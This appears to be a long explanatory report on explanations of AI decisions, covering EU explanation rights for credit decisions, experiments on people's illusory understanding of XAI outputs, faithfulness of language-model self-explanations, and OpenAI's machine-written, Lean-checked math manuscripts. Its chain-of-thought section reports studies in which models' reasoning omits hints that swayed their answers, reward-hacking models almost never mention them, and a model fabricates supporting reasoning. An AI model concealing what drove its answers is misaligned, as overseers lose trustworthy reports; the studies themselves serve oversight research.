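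Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Court also found that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

A company therefore can't satisfy this right by printing the weights of a network, even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that the weights explain the output. The lender's two rules might be acceptable, because the Court objected to complex formulas and these rules are only a few lines long. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is clear but unfaithful, such as the one about the applicant's district.

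The suggestion about varying the data comes close to a counterfactual explanation, and its usefulness to the applicant depends on how many variations the company has to describe. If the lender mentions only late payments, she can't tell that correcting the debt figure would have changed the decision, but she can if it covers every item it used. The GDPR also gives her a right to see the data that the lender holds about her, so she could find the wrong figure that way. She would still need the explanation to know whether the error affected the decision.

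### Article 86 and when it applies

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The systems covered include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

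Unlike the right in CK's case, this one does not depend on the decision being fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose file a loan officer reviewed after seeing the score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. It neither amended nor postponed Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. A law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), likewise says that the provisions not yet in force began to apply on that date unless they had been postponed.

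It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. But people can arguably already identify the relevant systems from the list in Annex III, without the classification rules.

A transitional provision is a bigger obstacle. Under Article 111, as amended by the Omnibus, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the systems' designs change significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this means a lender that uses the same model from 2026 into the 2030s would be exempt from Article 86 and the other rules for high-risk systems. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A court might read the exemption more narrowly, but until one does, a refused applicant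 has a much safer claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

### What the law requires of an explanation

One could read these provisions as requiring a company to disclose a true account of the calculation, to make that account intelligible, or to ensure that the person can contest the decision. Under the Court's ruling, a true account is not enough, since it can be too complex to satisfy the provisions. Choosing between the other two readings is harder.

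The Court of Justice of the European Union relies heavily on the ability to contest. It says that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their views on an automated decision and challenge it effectively, which they can't fully do unless they can understand the reasons for it. A recital in the AI Act similarly says that explanations should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The strongest statement is in the subtitle of the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which says that the explanation "must enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision".

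The press release is not binding, however, and the judgment is more cautious. The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if it enables a person to challenge the decision in "a real, profound and promising way". The Court of Justice did not adopt this standard in its answer. It ruled on what the company must explain and in what form, and did not require anyone to check whether CK had understood. It also did not say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself, which the expert's list of other people's scores was meant to let her do.

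The law seems best read as requiring a faithful explanation that a person in CK's position could use to contest the decision, whether or not she manages to do so. Companies could not meet a duty to make every individual able to contest, since some people won't read the letter. A duty merely to try would be too weak, because a company could meet it with a letter that nobody understands. A regulator could apply the standard by giving the company's letter to people similar to its customers, planting an error in some of their files, and seeing how many detect it and can say whether it mattered.

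This is a test of the ability to assess, and a letter could pass it without helping people predict or intervene. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people should be able both to hold decision-makers accountable and to navigate a system of rules to achieve their goals. The right in CK's case is mainly about accountability. If the refused applicant's debt really was 30, she has no mistake to contest, and even if the letter fully complies with her rights, she may still not know what would happen if her debt rose above 40.

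## What tests show about people who receive AI explanations

A letter explaining a refusal could meet every legal requirement and still leave the applicant understanding less than she thinks. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether explanations give people abilities, such as predicting a model's outputs or noticing its mistakes, or only the feeling of having them. In their experiments, people's ratings of an explanation often poorly predicted what they could do with it, and people could gain one ability without gaining another.

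### The feeling of understanding

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. He attributed much of the feeling to overconfidence, which makes people overrate what they know, and hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem predictable once they have learned it. If the lender cites late payments in its letter, for example, the applicant may feel that she knew it all along, but she might have felt the same if the lender had cited her debt.

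*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also argues that understanding often comes apart from the sense of it, and that this may happen to scientists as well as to ordinary people. It draws on experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues. Keil and Leonid Rozenblit published the best known of these in 2002. They first taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the remaining steps:

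1. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
2. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work.
3. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding again.

People claimed to understand more before they tried to explain than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004) likewise report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of procedures, stories and facts much more accurately than their knowledge of explanations.

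Trout's conclusion therefore seems right about mechanisms but too strong for some other kinds of knowledge. People can tell fairly well whether they know how to cook pasta, probably because they have tried it and know what success looks like. A complete understanding of a zipper is harder to define, and few people ever have to explain how a zipper works. People may also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts interact, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Similarly, an applicant who can name the three facts the lender uses may think she knows how the lender combines them.

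Rozenblit and Keil asked people about things they already thought they understood, whereas someone who receives an AI explanation has just read it. This may make the illusion of understanding worse. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them.

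However, researchers have to set people a task to find out what they can do with an explanation, because a fall in people's ratings of their own understanding does not measure their ability. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon also exposes people's illusion of understanding an unrelated one. The attempt may therefore lower their confidence in general as well as reveal particular gaps.

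### Predicting a model's outputs

XAI researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested in two ways whether explanations help people make such predictions.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. Afterward, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

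These designs fixed two faults in earlier experiments. Some researchers had shown participants explanations of the outputs they had to predict. This can give the answer away, since a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability. Participants could also do well by working out the correct answer themselves, because a good model is usually right. Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so this strategy no longer worked.

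Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about two neural networks, one judging whether film reviews were positive and the other whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Apart from LIME, the explanations were:

- **Anchor**, a rule that makes the output very likely whenever it applies.
- **Prototype**, which compares the input with a similar known example.
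- **Decision Boundary**, which edits the input step by step until the output changes.
- **Composite**, which combines all four.

The table gives the change in the percentage of correct predictions once participants had explanations. Without explanations, average accuracy was between 63% and 71%. Bold marks statistically significant changes. The last column gives participants' average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output.

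| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Rating (reviews, incomes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.8, 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.9, 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** | 4.5, 4.2 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.9, 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.5, 5.1 |

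Only two of the twenty changes are significant, and about one would be expected to look significant by chance. The twenty changes are also not independent, because the columns for the two tests reuse the responses in the columns for the two subjects. But the margins of error are about 8 to 13 points either way, so a method with no significant effect may still be useful. The experiment is better evidence that the benefits of explanations are hard to detect than that there are none.

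A true explanation can fail to help people predict what a model will do when its input changes. In one case, the model rated a review positive when it called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". In the altered version, the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the model rated it negative. Anchor's explanation of the original output was the single word "bittersweet", which gave no information about reviews without that word. LIME listed five words, but their weights were too small to suggest that the output would change. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right. Like the applicant who knew only the rule for debts up to 40, the participants lacked the information they needed to predict the new case.

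People's ratings of explanations did not show which ones would help them. They rated the Composite explanations of incomes at 5.1 out of 7, although their accuracy barely changed. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Ratings and accuracy may still be weakly related, but an XAI developer could not use the ratings to choose a method.

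### A loan model that people thought they understood

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to a random forest that predicted a borrower's risk of missing a payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each entry shaded red or blue to show its Shapley value, a measure of how far it raised or lowered the predicted risk. For instance, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%.

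The participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each task. In an online study of 107 people, the average ratings were:

- 4.33 after studying the predictions without explanations
- 4.75 after exploring the explanations
- 4.61 after writing an account of how the model worked
- 4.63 after a test of eight predictions
- 3.64 after seeing the results of the test.

By the end, participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. On average, they answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. In a separate study, 40 people did the tasks with a supervisor and answered an average of 2.85 correctly. They rated their understanding at an average of 4.60 after the explanations, 3.95 when they had to write their account, and 3.73 at the end.

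The participants had learned something about the model, but it is unclear how much they learned from the explanations, because everyone who took the test had seen them. The ratings and the test also measured slightly different things. A rating of 4 meant that someone thought they understood which features mattered most. For most of the test, they had to place a borrower's risk in the correct fifth of the range from 0 to 100%, which is harder. Their average error was only a little over one fifth of the range, so many wrong answers were close.

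These reservations make the illusion look smaller, but it remains. The online participants significantly lowered their ratings only after seeing their poor marks, not after writing their accounts or taking the test. Outside an experiment, an applicant who reads an explanation usually gets no marks, so her first impression of how well she understands it may never change.

### Predicting a model and correcting its mistakes

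*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether people who can predict what a model will do also notice when it goes wrong. Participants used a model to estimate the prices of apartments in New York. Some saw its formula and others saw only its estimates, and the model used either two features or eight. The different versions gave the same estimates for nearly all the apartments, so differences in what people did came from how the researchers presented the model.

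For each apartment in the first experiment, participants predicted the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate, and then gave their own. People who saw the two-feature model's formula were by far the best at predicting its estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model's estimates without its formula. They would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's estimates.

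The last apartment was an unusual one that the researchers made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who had seen either formula corrected this mistake less than those who had seen none. Calculated from the published test statistics, the harm to correction was about 0.2 standard deviations, much smaller than the simple formula's benefit to prediction of about 0.9. The harm appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, how far people departed from the model's estimate did not differ reliably between groups in either experiment.

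Predicting the model's estimate and correcting it require different knowledge. People could predict the estimate just by knowing how the number of bathrooms affected it, but to correct it they had to notice that the apartment was unusual and know something about what buyers want.

This explains why seeing the formula did not help people correct the model, but not why it made them worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and those who later saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note marked certain apartments as unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing a formula almost disappeared. Both results suggest that the formula distracted people from facts they could use.

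### Making decisions with an AI's advice

Most people who use an AI system want to make a good decision, not to predict the system. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks directly. People saw photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. An explanation could reveal a mistake, for example by listing avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

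In one experiment, 183 people predicted an AI's answers to a question about the fat in meals. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI explained its answers by showing similar meals or by listing ingredients, and 62% said they would prefer to use the AI that showed similar meals. In another experiment, 102 people answered the question themselves. Those without AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw only its answers 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%. This time, 63% of the people who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the lists of ingredients, and 65% trusted them more.

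But the ingredient lists were worse for catching errors: when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time if they saw ingredients and 63% of the time if they saw similar meals. They reported understanding the AI equally well with both. A developer who had tested how well people predicted the AI's answers would have found no difference between the explanations, and one who had asked the people making decisions which they preferred would have chosen the lists.

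People were right 68% of the time when they saw the AI's answers without explanations, and 74% of the time with explanations. The 68% is uncertain because only 19 people saw answers without explanations. People who saw explanations did much better than they would have done alone, but no better than the AI, since copying its answer every time would have made them right 75% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people avoid mental effort when they can. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can simply accept the answer, especially if checking it would mean working out how much fat each ingredient contains. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, most preferred the similar meals, like the people in the prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay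 more attention. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people decided best if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which fits the improvement in the third apartment experiment.

### Recognizing when an AI is wrong

In March 2025, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues tested whether people could tell if an image classifier had made a mistake (*See What I Mean?*, 2025). Each of 455 online participants judged 16 images. Each image came with a heatmap, which uses colour to show how much each part of the image contributed to the classifier's answer. More than half of the participants said they had at least intermediate experience with XAI.

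Participants were right only 51.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random, but their average confidence was 73%. They gave one of the two verdicts about 70% of the time when it was correct and about 67% of the time when it was not, so their answers were almost unrelated to whether the classifier was right.

Labarta and colleagues also measured effort and confidence separately from performance, to test a model in which understanding moves from seeing an explanation, to taking in its content, to drawing conclusions about the AI. The 78 participants with impaired vision, most of them colour-blind, found the task harder and were less confident than the others, but they were no less accurate. A colour scheme designed for colour-blind people did not close the gaps in difficulty and confidence. An explanation can thus feel harder to use without being less useful, although a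 difference in accuracy is hard to detect when everyone is close to guessing.

Nobody judged the images without a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the heatmaps helped, harmed or had no effect. They may have been of little use because a classifier can rely on the right part of a photograph and still name the wrong species of fish. A heatmap that correctly shows where the evidence was may not show whether the classifier interpreted it correctly.

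Explanations in words do not necessarily solve this problem. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes an experiment with a system that answers questions about images and explains its answers in sentences. The researchers altered some of the images given to the system but showed participants the originals in full colour. Participants then judged what the system could do, including whether it could recognize colours. Even in this simple case, they had difficulty using the explanations to judge its abilities accurately.

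Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe how such a mistake could do harm. A doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation agrees with her beliefs, even though the AI's actual reasoning does not. This is a problem for their own definition of a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, because an explanation that fits her beliefs too well gives her no reason to check them. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence of this danger from an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani. People trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations of it as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

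### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments were short. Chromik's online participants spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, and Buçinca's finished their whole task in seven to ten minutes on average. Someone who works with a model every day has far more time to learn how it behaves, and an applicant who badly needs a loan has more reason to study the explanation she receives than a stranger paid a few dollars to read it. The supervised participants in Chromik's study spent more than twice as long on the explanations as the online ones, and their predictions were closer to the model's. But they were different people working under different conditions, so the extra time may not be the reason.

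The models were also small or simulated, and four of the experiments are more than five years old, so they provide little evidence of how well people would understand the systems companies use today. The findings about readers are likely to last longer, because people's overconfidence and dislike of effort do not depend on which model they are reading about.

A more serious gap is that none of the five main experiments tested whether people could act to change an output, which the refused applicant most needs to do. People do try to use explanations this way. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of how ordinary users respond to XAI methods, all the participants readily understood charts of feature attributions. One saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in a prediction about health, and decided to change what they ate rather than go to the gym every day. But the chart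 showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, not what would happen if the participant changed their diet, and asking whether the chart was clear would not have revealed this mistake.

There is also little evidence about transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to cases unlike those studied. The apartment with three bathrooms tested this, as did some of Hase and Bansal's altered reviews, which no real critic would have written. None of the experiments tested people again days or weeks later.

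Researchers have proposed helping people with conversation instead of a fixed explanation. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) argue that people need more flexible and personal answers to their questions about AI. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses conversation to correct readers who apply an explanation beyond its scope, as the applicant did when she used the first rule for a debt of 50. The aim is promising, but a pleasant conversation could also make people feel they understand more without improving their abilities, so it needs the same tests. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from an AI.

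Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as substitutes for human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these substitutes can predict the outputs of the model being explained without relying on the explanation. Comparing predictions made with and without explanations, as Hase and Bansal do, would help detect this, but it wouldn't show whether a person could use the explanation.

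Better tests would also have to credit people for knowing when an explanation does not apply. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input so that an explanation covering only a few cases would not look better than it was. This was reasonable, but a participant who saw that the rule about "bittersweet" did not apply to the altered review still had to guess.

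## Explanations and proofs written by language models

In most of those experiments, a separate method such as LIME produced the explanation, or the researchers showed people a small model's formula. A language model can explain its own answers in ordinary language. Language models also write mathematical proofs, including hundreds that OpenAI published in October 2026. A model's account of its own answer is easy to follow, but it is hard to tell whether the account is true. A computer can establish that a proof is correct, however, even if nobody can follow it.

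### Plausible, faithful and useful for prediction

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that bacon is pork and that people don't commonly eat pork in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered no.

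The explanation is plausible, meaning that people judge it factually correct and coherent. It would be faithful if it agreed with the process that produced the answer, and simulatable if people could use it to predict the model's other answers. An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. Chen and colleagues note that a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful but hardly simulatable. The sandwich explanation is plausible but led readers to a wrong prediction.

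The explanation could have been faithful even though it led to a wrong prediction. GPT-4 may have relied on the fact about pork for the first question and on something else for the second. Its explanation would then be true of the first answer but mislead anyone who used it to predict the second, just as the lender's first rule would mislead an applicant with a debt of 50.

### Checking what readers infer

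Chen and colleagues turned the sandwich problem into a test, which they call counterfactual simulatability. Other researchers had already tested whether people could predict a model's answers to altered inputs, but not with explanations in free-form prose. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions, up to ten for each explanation.
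3. A person reads the explanation and decides which answer it implies to each related question, or that it implies none.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the researchers count how many of the person's predictions were right.

If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, the reader should predict that it will also say penguins can fly. Readers may use general knowledge to fill gaps, but they must follow the explanation wherever it applies. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, while "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether they can. Unlike Hase and Bansal's participants, these readers did not have to guess when an explanation did not imply an answer.

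On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, readers predicted GPT-3.5's answers correctly about 77% of the time and GPT-4's between 81% and 84% of the time. Explanations that the models wrote before answering were no better, overall, than those they wrote afterwards. How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it helped them predict the model's answers (a correlation of about 0.02), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at nearly 0.4. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more useful.

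The test has no comparison with readers who saw only the model's first answer, so readers might have made some of the correct predictions without the explanations. Hong and Roth (2026) added this comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

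The participants' notes help explain the small gain. An explanation was useful when it gave a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, and people had to guess. Some explanations misled people. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a persuasive detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

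When Hong and Roth used language models as readers, the explanations seemed far more valuable, raising accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may have arisen because these readers could decline to predict, and did so less often once they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so results from such readers are weak evidence of what a person would learn.

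### Explanations from a stranger

The largest of these studies, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), used language models as readers. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. In one task, a model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease and explained its verdict. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, what verdict it would give on a real patient who differed from the first in at most two respects.

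Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit of explanations as the share of readers' errors they remove. If readers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, that share is a quarter. Across the 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%. By the same measure, explanations removed only about 5% of the errors made by Hong and Roth's human readers, although the tasks and models were different.

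For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Another of their experiments suggests that this definition is too broad. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and the replacements helped observers nearly as much. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose own explanations removed 35.9% of the observers' errors, compared with 31.7% for the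 replacements. For the other four families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues emphasize that a model's own explanations helped predict its answers more than another model's explanations did, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference was consistent, so they may be right. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's computation. The most likely reason is that language models judge heart disease in similar ways, so a sensible argument for a verdict helps predict what any of them will conclude. An explanation can therefore help predict a model's answer without reporting anything about how the model reached it.

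### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks more promising than an explanation written afterwards, because the reasoning could have helped produce the answer. The 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tests whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. The researchers added a hint pointing to one of the options in multiple-choice questions. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

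*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Training the models on whether their answers were right improved these rates somewhat, then stopped helping. When training had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

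Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. The answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

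These percentages are less exact than they look. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The hint test is also becoming less informative because, as Mayne and colleagues point out, newer models are less easily swayed by hints. Contradictory questions can test faithfulness without hints. If a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, and gives a different argument each time, it probably did not rely on both arguments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, but still not always faithful.

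Researchers can also look inside the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where it had made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given, with no sign of this in the text. The same survey reports that written reasoning has more influence on the answer when the problem is computationally harder and the model was trained specifically to reason. On easy questions a model may not need the reasoning it writes, much as a person who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out the sum of seven eights.

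A model's reasoning can leave out a hint without containing any false sentences, and its argument for option A may be sound. But the model would have chosen another option without the hint, so the reasoning omits the fact most important to a reader who wants to know what would have changed the answer. This fault is worse than the one in the lender's first rule, which included everything that decided the applicant's own case.

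Suppose the lender replaces its two rules with a language model that also writes the decision letters, and the refused applicant reads that her late payments were the reason. She can't tell from the letter whether it accurately reports why the model refused her or only gives the reason a sensible lender would give. The lender can get some evidence by entering her application again with one fewer late payment, and then with a different address, to see whether the decision changes.

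### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

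Some of the claims would be major discoveries if correct, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed either proof. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

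Many of the proofs come with a formal version in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that 300 results were formalized. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others.

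### What Lean certifies

To use Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in complete logical detail, and the program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. An author who wants to skip a step can write "sorry" in its place. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August, and Quartz (2026) reported that the word appeared nowhere in their formal proofs, so no step had been skipped in this way. (An author can also add an assumption as a new axiom, so a careful reader checks the list of axioms as well.)

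Lean doesn't check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone formalizes Diophantus's theorem that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares, but lets the letters stand for real numbers instead of integers. The formal statement is then trivial, because every non-negative real number is a sum of two squares (for example, 7 = (√7)² + 0²). Lean will accept a very short proof, which is valid but doesn't establish the theorem about integers.

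People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions, but not the proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that independent mathematicians must also assess the assumptions and significance of a verified result. A certificate doesn't cover the manuscript published with the formal proof. The manuscript may contain a mistake that the formal proof avoids, or leave out the idea that makes the proof work.

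### What a reader of a checked proof can do

Once a mathematician has a certificate and has checked that it is for the right statement, she can stop looking for a counterexample and use the theorem to prove others, even if she hasn't read the proof. If the claim about the Riemann zeta function is confirmed, number theorists could immediately use it to improve their estimates of how many primes there are below a given number. In Avigad's terms, the mathematician has a new module that she can use without knowing what is inside it.

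These are real abilities, but they concern the theorem rather than the proof. She would have the same abilities if an oracle had told her that the theorem was true. To understand the proof by Avigad's standard, she would need to be able to do things like outline it, explain why it takes the approach it does, and adapt it to a related problem.

Early reactions suggest that some of the October manuscripts give readers little help with this. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware reports that other critics complain that mathematicians can't build on results without knowing how the model achieved them.

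More enthusiastic reactions mostly concern what the model proved, and people can admire a theorem greatly before they learn anything from its proof. The Hindustan Times article *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a human who proved the Riemann result would receive "an instant Fields Medal".

None of this tests what readers can do. The reactions came within days, whereas mathematicians often need months or years to absorb a major proof by a human. A test would be to give specialists a manuscript and time to study it, then ask them to prove a variant of the theorem. Machine-written proofs are also not always hard to follow. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians challenged AI developers with ten problems from their own research, which they had solved but not yet published. Experts judged one solution by an OpenAI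 model to be "completely correct and also quite beautiful".

A formal proof also lets readers experiment. A mathematician can delete an assumption from a Lean file and see which lines fail, just as researchers change one part of a neural network and watch the effect. Such experiments could lead someone to the idea behind a proof that no one has explained, but the work would be slow if the file was long and badly organized.

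### Avigad on what mathematicians should do

*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes a formal proof that was correct but of little use. In 2024, Maryna Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began a project to formalize her theorem about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, and volunteers joined later. They wrote a detailed informal plan and were working through it when the company Math Inc. used its AI system, Gauss, to finish the formal proof without telling them.

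Avigad calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem. The participants wanted to understand Viazovska's results better and build libraries of definitions and lemmas for later projects. AI-generated proofs tend to be wordy and serve only the task at hand, so the participants feared that no one would improve the code once Math Inc. had declared the job done. The company has since agreed to credit the team and help revise the code.

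His verdict doesn't fully apply to the October manuscripts. Their correctness is very much in doubt, so a certificate for one of them is very useful. But the work that the sphere-packing team cared about most still has to be done after a manuscript is certified.

In the same essay, Avigad expects AI to prove theorems better than people soon, and tells mathematicians to "own" the technology instead of fighting it. He wants them to help develop it for their own purposes, and to teach students to use it wisely while still giving them mathematical intuition and understanding. His own theory complicates this teaching. If understanding consists of abilities, we have to decide whether to count what a student can do with ChatGPT or only what she can do without it. With it, she can solve problems that she couldn't solve alone, and engineers will have such tools at work. The answer presumably depends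 on what she needs the understanding for. If she has to notice when ChatGPT is wrong, for example, she needs some abilities that don't depend on it.

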